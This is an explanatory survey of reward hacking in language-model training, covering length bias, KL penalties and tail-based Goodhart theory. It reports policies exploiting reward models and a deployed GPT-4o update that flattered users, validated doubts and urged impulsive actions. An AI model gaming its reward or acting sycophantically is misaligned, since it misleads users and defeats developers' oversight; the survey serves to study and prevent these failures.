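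In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings: general questions from WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange with preferences derived from upvotes, and conversations from RLCD, a dataset with automatically generated preferences. They grouped answers from before and after training into length bands of 20 tokens and measured the gain within each band. Since answers in the same band have similar lengths, this gain must come mostly from something other than length. The last column gives the within-band gain as a share of the total gain.

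| Setting | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the policy earned nearly all of its extra reward by writing longer answers. The table also shows that a weak tendency in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. The longer WebGPT answer was preferred only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn. Their models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs and became confident mostly for pairs where the longer answer had been preferred. Most of the confident but wrong predictions favoured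 the longer answer.

The team then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the policy trained on this formula to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the learned reward.

The judge's bias towards long answers can't fully explain the results of training on length. The WebGPT policy trained this way averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped, because repetitive padding would have moved the policy far from its reference and more descriptive writing would not. Without the penalty, the win rate for length training fell to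 53%.

Newer models also drift towards longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models against Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model scores answers to difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while the average length of its answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

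They repeated the run with each reward divided by 1 + 0.33ℓ/ℓ̄, where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length for its prompt. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The model scored 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so it had not needed the extra length to improve.

Penalising long answers can push the policy towards a different exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against the same reward model, in separate runs that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

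Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward moved from length to confidence. The length penalty may also have contributed more directly, because caveats take up tokens and dropping them reduces the penalty. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have judged the penalty a success. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that a reward based on length introduced new hacks when a language model was the judge.

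The policies in that dialogue project also learned to reaffirm what the other speaker had said, at length and with excessive politeness. This resembles sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Preference data can encourage it. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants were sycophantic and that human preference data measurably tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would still reward flattery, so making it more accurate on such data can't solve the problem.

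Formatting can bias a reward model in much the same way as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph count as a separate bias and measures it by counting paragraph breaks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO-trained models similarly exploit length when trained for long enough.

### What the reward model leaves out

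True reward can fall even if the proxy correctly measures everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world in which people value several attributes but the agent's proxy reward depends on only some of them. A shared constraint limits all the attributes, so beyond some point one can improve only if another gets worse.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, but because attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designers reward only A and B, which are easier to measure.

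In one example, the system starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, which uses the whole budget. The agent then raises A and B together and lowers C and D by equal amounts to stay within the budget.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy reward, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of that amount. When A has reached 7, the same increase reduces diversity by seven times that amount. True utility therefore rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The same proxy was useful while revenue and engagement were scarce and became harmful once they were plentiful.

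Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state could not have been final.

A further theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When these conditions hold, using a more sophisticated or conservative optimisation algorithm makes no difference to the eventual result. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for them to hold, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less compared with what it displaces.

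The argument applies less directly to language models. The shared budget might be the length of an answer, the reader's attention or the permitted KL divergence. But some qualities, such as correctness and clarity, often improve together, and a policy that starts well short of its limits can improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Reward models also tend to underweight an aspect of quality rather than omit it completely, and developers stop their runs long before optimisation is complete. Still, the argument shows that a decline can happen without unfamiliar answers or spurious features. Gao and colleagues note that the argument's curves look very similar to their own.

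Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in proxy reward also raises true utility. Alternatively, the designers can keep updating the proxy to reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, those are A and B until all four attributes reach 5. Small steps under this scheme are guaranteed to increase true utility if the agent doesn't waste resources and the designers react quickly enough.

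### Cases in deployed systems

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because DeepSeek had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. A figure in the supplement shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined.

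DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The team also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, which may have reduced length bias but evidently didn't prevent reward hacking.

The cause of the decline is less clear from the figure. DeepSeek attributes it to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. But the reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, so programming ability may have declined because the reward didn't measure it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument. A curve of human-rated helpfulness would help to separate these explanations, but the supplement's discussion of the problem doesn't include one. It also doesn't compare different cut-offs, so 400 steps looks like a cautious choice rather than a measured optimum.

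In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused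 too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials were a weak check because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well both in training and in the trial. The case shows that changing the weights of rewards can lead to a behaviour that one of them had suppressed, but not that a longer run caused the problem, because OpenAI did not publish reward curves.

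OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI traced it to the reward for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed this reward, but no simple rule can score playfulness.

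OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality's instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the affected answers then entered the data for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The habit was mostly harmless, but a more damaging one could presumably spread in the same way if a reward favoured it.

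### Warning signs during a run

The proxy reward rises in both good and bad runs, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends watching it together with other measurements. When a policy hacks the reward through repetition, the reward typically stays flat or rises while the KL divergence rises, the text degenerates into loops, and an independent judge's score falls.

KL divergence also rises during healthy learning, and some unwanted habits barely increase it. If a word appears in 1% of answers and training raises that to 2.75%, this change alone requires a divergence of only about 0.01 nats.

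Answer length is easy to track, and tracking it would have revealed the problem in many of the experiments above. But answers can also grow longer for legitimate reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards, wrote longer and longer reasoning while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Stable or falling length does not guarantee quality either, as the overconfident policies in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment showed.

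When the reward has several parts, they can move in opposite directions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques of answers, with one reward for the critique and another for the final verdict. Late in a long run, the model repeated the same criticism and its outputs became excessively long. The critique reward surged while the verdict reward declined, which a total score could have hidden for some time. The size of the policy's gradient and the spread of scores on each dimension of quality can also signal drift, and some defences respond to them automatically.

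A judge model kept out of training is more useful if it is harder to fool. In the dialogue project, the hacks that worked on a 3-billion-parameter judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had considered too expensive to use for training. Using a stronger model only for occasional checks would cost much less.

A policy can improve on one test while getting worse on another. When Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary GRPO, its Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 but its AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. A developer who ran only Arena-Hard would have seen no reason to stop training.

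DeepSeek's Codeforces results were a clear warning of drift, but tests with checkable answers cover only some abilities. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA but not on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

Developers often test a corrected reward model by checking how well it ranks a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed this way can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the collection. The difference appears only in the new answers a policy writes after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out a shift in bias. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against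 the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the policies' answers.

Reading samples can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. Expert testers sensed something was wrong with GPT-4o, and users and employees noticed the goblins. But such evidence is slow to gather and easy to overrule when the metrics look good.

None of these checks can reveal an exploit that the policy hasn't yet discovered. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted biases in a judge, such as a bias towards self-praise. In several runs, the proxy reward eventually kept climbing while a clean score levelled off or fell. The step at which this began varied widely, and in two settings it never happened. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was so rare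 in those settings that the policy would have needed many more steps to find it. A run that has looked healthy for a thousand steps may therefore still go wrong later, even if the reward model and the prompts stay the same.

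## A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers can't know in advance which of a reward model's errors a policy will exploit, but they can use a KL penalty to lower the policy's reward as it moves away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on.

### The objective and its solution

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

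where r is the proxy reward. The coefficient β works like a price: moving a little further from the reference policy pays only if it brings at least β of extra proxy reward per nat. In practice, the training code subtracts β ln(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled answer. An answer that the policy writes 20 times as often as the reference policy did loses 3.0β, and one that it now writes less often gains a bonus.

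DPO relies on a known form for the best possible policy, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of it. Writing out the divergence and taking −β outside the sum gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction looks like a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

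$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also point out that the penalty would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie, and loses the variety of the original model.

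Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different projects are therefore comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of zero and a variance of one on the reference policy's answers.

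### One overrated answer at two penalty strengths

Suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of summary of the gymnastics post. Most are plain, some are accurate and complete, and one in a hundred is padded with invented details. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives padded summaries a reward of 2 instead of their true reward of −2. The last three columns show the reference policy and the optimal policies for β = 1 and β = 0.2.

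| | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0 | 0 | 70% | 44.8% | 0.3% |
| Accurate summary | 1 | 1 | 29% | 50.5% | 16.3% |
| Padded summary | −2 | 2 | 1% | 4.7% | 83.4% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.27 | 0.41 | −1.51 |
| Divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.15 | 3.58 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07, and then divides each result by their sum, 1.56. A policy that settles at this optimum writes the padded summary less than 5% of the time, however long the run lasts. At β = 0.2, the padded summary's multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which far outweighs its low starting probability.

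Of the two better-scoring summaries, the padded one becomes more likely when β falls below 0.30. The reference policy produces the accurate one 29 times as often, but the padded one scores 1 point higher, which outweighs that difference once 1/β exceeds ln 29, or 3.37. In general, the penalty protects against an overrated answer only if the reference policy produces that answer rarely enough to offset the error in its score, and heavy-tailed errors can break this condition.

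Even at β = 1, the padded summary's probability rises by the largest factor, 4.7, compared with 1.7 for the accurate summary. The penalty limits how strongly the policy acts on the reward model's ranking but does not change the ranking itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes it as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

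The example also shows that a weak penalty only delays the damage. Suppose a run at β = 0.2 starts from the reference policy, and each small update multiplies every answer's probability by the exponential of a small fraction of its penalised reward. The policy then passes through the optimal policies for all larger values of β before it reaches the optimum for β = 0.2. True reward rises from 0.27 to a peak of 0.42 near the optimum for β = 0.8, falls below its starting value near the optimum for β = 0.47, and ends at −1.51. Without a penalty, the policy would follow the same path and continue until it wrote only padded summaries. In this idealised case, the penalty only determines where on the path the policy stops.

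### Steering the divergence to a target

Choosing β doesn't fix the distance in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\qquad\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

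Here e_t is the relative error, and the clip function keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a current divergence of 10.5, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double. This limit keeps training smooth but makes the controller slow to respond to a sudden change.

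The team used a target of 10 nats for a policy that continued stories in a positive tone and 6 nats for one that wrote vivid descriptions. In these tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because raters judged only the style and the team relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

If the divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β, which weakens the penalty and encourages the policy to move further from the starting model, towards the target. The controller does not use any measure of quality, so if a policy starts exploiting the reward model at 8 nats and the target is 10, the controller will still weaken the penalty.

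Ziegler and colleagues also checked how close PPO comes to the theoretical optimum, π*. They used a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimated the reward of π* by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO's reward was well below the optimum for the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

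### Tests of the penalty

Human ratings gave early support for a moderate penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that raters scored policies poorly when β was 0 or 2, and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. The comparison doesn't show whether an unpenalised run in that training setup would have done as well if OpenAI had stopped it sooner.

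Gao and colleagues used a more direct test to find that a penalty affects gold reward in the same way as stopping early. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size at several penalty strengths and plotted gold reward against divergence from the initial policy. The runs all followed the same curve. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier in training, but at any given divergence it was no higher than without one. The policies in the idealised example behave the same way.

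The proxy reward, by contrast, was higher at a given divergence when the team used a penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages changes that earn no reward. The extra proxy reward brought no extra quality in this experiment, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They mostly used PPO's defaults and ran this test with only one policy size and one reward model size. They also noticed that PPO's built-in restraint on each update, which measures distance from a recent policy rather than the initial one, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

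A newer experiment with different models and GRPO agrees with theirs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had labelled the judge's training data and also served as the gold judge. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy hacked the reward in a similar way at every weight.

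That experiment is weaker evidence about the curve, because the team plotted scores against training steps rather than divergence. Even the largest weight may have been too small to hold the policy near its starting point. A strong enough penalty must prevent the hacking, since it prevents nearly all change. A useful weight would stop the decline while preserving most of the improvement, and none of the five did.

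The penalty still has a practical advantage over stopping by hand. A penalised policy eventually settles, so a developer who measures quality only occasionally is less likely to miss the peak by a wide margin. But choosing the right β, like choosing the right step to stop at, requires knowing roughly where true reward will start to fall.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that stops a run before true reward can fall, without measuring true reward during the run. The paper uses small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as the weights. The proxy and the true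 reward are therefore two directions in the same space, and the angle θ between them measures how much they disagree.

At first, training moves the policy straight along the proxy direction, which also raises true reward if θ is below 90°. But the possible frequencies have limits, which form flat walls around the space of policies. When the policy reaches a wall, training moves it along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, and true reward may fall in that direction.

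Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy direction. The true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's, so its angle with the step is at most φ + θ. True reward cannot fall while that sum is 90° or less, which is the same as requiring

$$\cos\varphi\ \ge\ \sin\theta$$

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the fastest possible gain. Training stops as soon as this share drops below sin θ. If the developer believes θ is at most 30°, training ends when the proxy reward is rising at half its maximum rate. With a bound of 10°, training can continue until the rate has fallen to 17% of the maximum.

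Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of environments, rewards and settings. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops when any true reward compatible with the bound might start to fall, although most of these would have kept rising.

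The guarantee depends on knowing an upper limit for the angle θ. If the developer sets the limit too high, the run only stops sooner than necessary, but if it is too low, the policy may over-optimise as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expensive judgements of true reward, such as expert ratings.

The rule also requires the frequency of every action in every state. For a language model, that means every possible next token after every possible text, so a developer could only estimate the frequencies from samples. Using KL divergence instead probably wouldn't work. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence, even while gold reward was falling. There would have been little drop in the proxy's rate of gain to trigger the rule.

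### Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes omit the penalty when a program checks the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rule comparing an answer with the known solution is just as reliable when the policy is far from the starting model, so the policy has no need to stay close. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument for rewards that combine checkable correctness with a penalty on length.

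*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models that reason at length, says that such models have to move far from their initial distribution. Reports on two language models also support leaving out the penalty. *MiMo* (2025) found that training remained stable without it, and *Olmo 3* (2025) states that removing it did not lead to over-optimisation.

One reason to keep the penalty even when the reward is accurate is that staying close to the starting model can help preserve abilities the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) compares two runs on reasoning tasks with models that handle both images and text. The model without a penalty scored higher at most steps, but its performance later declined, while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this to forgetting.

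The case for dropping the penalty doesn't extend to learned rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping it when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking. They acknowledge that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and they propose replacing it with gradient regularization.

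### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers can also apply the constraint earlier, by using DPO to train a policy that stays close to its reference and then continuing with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more conservative starting policies exploit the reward model more.

One experiment used three versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of general preference data, at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference model. Each version was then trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

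Sahoo and colleagues measured damage by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their values at the start of the run, then subtracting the true reward from the proxy. They added up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

They propose that strong conservatism concentrates the policy on a narrow range of answers, that the reward models therefore disagree more about those answers, and that reinforcement learning then exploits the disagreement. The standard deviation of the three reward models' scores did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

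The evidence for the start of the chain is poor. Before reinforcement learning, the three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their output is), at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper states that entropy cannot rise as β increases, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. In the three-summary example, raising β from 0.2 to 1 increases the entropy from 0.46 to 0.85 nats. The paper also concludes that conservatism pushes answers away from the reward models' training data, but in its own measurements the most conservative policy's answers were closest to those data.

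The damage figures are doubtful too. The difference between proxy and true reward was negative for most of the training, meaning that the true reward was ahead of the proxy relative to their starting values. In the least conservative run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula divides by the starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001, so the measured accuracy at the start of that run was probably zero. Any later correct answer would then have made the difference hugely negative, and the damage total excludes negative periods. This alone may explain why the least conservative version received the lowest damage score.

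The experiment also can't separate the effect of a conservative start from that of a stronger penalty later, because Sahoo and colleagues made the strength of the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage proportional to the β used in DPO. If β had no effect, three results would still fall in the observed order one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance is unfounded. Its recommended upper limit of β = 1.082 comes from fitting a curve with three free coefficients to three points, which always fits perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues say this fit is not strong evidence for the shape of the curve.

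All the models came from the Qwen3 family. One clear counterexample from a single family could in principle refute the claim that a more conservative start always reduces reward hacking, but it couldn't establish the reverse as a general rule. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more values of β, other model families and other tasks. It would be more useful to first repeat the experiment on the same models with a fixed penalty in the second stage, several random seeds and plain accuracy curves, to find out whether the effect exists.

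## When a small divergence still allows a large error

A KL penalty discourages an overrated answer only if the policy has to move far from the reference model to produce it often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some distributions of reward no penalty is strong enough, because there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, a divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no gain in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Whether it can happen depends on how quickly very high scores become rare.

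### Heavy and light tails

Let F̄(t) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above t. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if F̄(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) F̄(t) grows without limit for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal, Student's t and Pareto distributions have heavy ones.

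Take a Pareto distribution with F̄(t) = 1/t² for scores of 1 and above. The average score is 2. One answer in a trillion scores above a million, and those answers average two million. Now suppose the policy changes so that one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, with all other answers becoming very slightly rarer to make room. The average score rises by 2,000,000/100,000, or 20. The divergence is

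$$10^{-5}\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}}+(1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.00016-0.00001=0.00015\ \text{nats}$$

Under a standard normal distribution, where K nats buy a gain of at most √(2K), the same budget would buy less than 0.02.

With a higher threshold, the same gain under the Pareto distribution requires even less divergence. If one answer in 100 million scores above a billion, the average again rises by 20, but the divergence is only 0.0000002 nats. In general, raising the probability of exceeding t from F̄(t) to c/t adds at least about c to the average and produces a divergence of roughly (c/t) ln(1/F̄(t)) nats when t is large. For an exponential distribution, the logarithm equals t, so the divergence stays near c however high the threshold is. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows with t², so the divergence rises with the threshold. For a heavy-tailed distribution,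 the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero.

A policy can make this change by multiplying the probability of every answer above the threshold by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. The divergence between the new policy and the original then equals the divergence between their score distributions. If true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly increase under such a small divergence, so nearly all the extra score is error.

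When the reward has a heavy upper tail, raising β doesn't solve the problem, because the average of e^(r/β), the factor by which the optimal policy would reweight answers, is infinite for every β. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because at 0.00015 nats almost every answer comes from practically the same distribution as before training. The theorem describes a run whose reward rises sharply while its ordinary answers stay the same, and it doesn't establish how bad the rare exploits are. A language model with a limited answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over that range.

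### Light tails and independent errors

The opposite result holds when the proxy reward is the sum of a true reward V and an independent error X, both light-tailed. If V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The factor e^((V+X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the optimal policy reweights true reward exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors.

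This argument works only if the error's tail decays faster than every exponential, a condition missing from the theorem. An exponentially distributed error X is light-tailed under the definition above, but the average of e^(X/β) is infinite when β is small enough.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It would mean that the size of a reward model's error is unrelated to the quality of the answer. But in practice, policies exploit reward models' tendency to overrate particular kinds of answers, such as padded or flattering ones.

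Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which light tails alone are not enough. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers perfectly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre answers in between. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold. If the errors were the same size but independent of true reward, the average would keep growing.

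They suspect that dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. In the comments on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one participant argues that the outcome then depends mostly on how good the answers with extreme errors are. Another replies that without independence the theory predicts effectively nothing.

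Other theorists disagree about how much dependence matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and concluded that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the tails are light. The counterexample shows that dependence can still reduce the achievable gain from unlimited to at most 1.

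### Measurements of reward tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real reference policy produces. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

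Random sampling is little help in studying very rare answers, such as those that matter in the Pareto example, which occur once in a trillion samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used accelerated coordinate gradient, a search method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, but its natural log probability under Llama was −1,339.7.

Suppose a policy writes that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The divergence is about 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. The paper reports this result, although its formula has a sign error. The average reward rises by only 0.019 or 0.026, depending on whether Llama's average score is 0.33 or −0.33 (the paper gives both). If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

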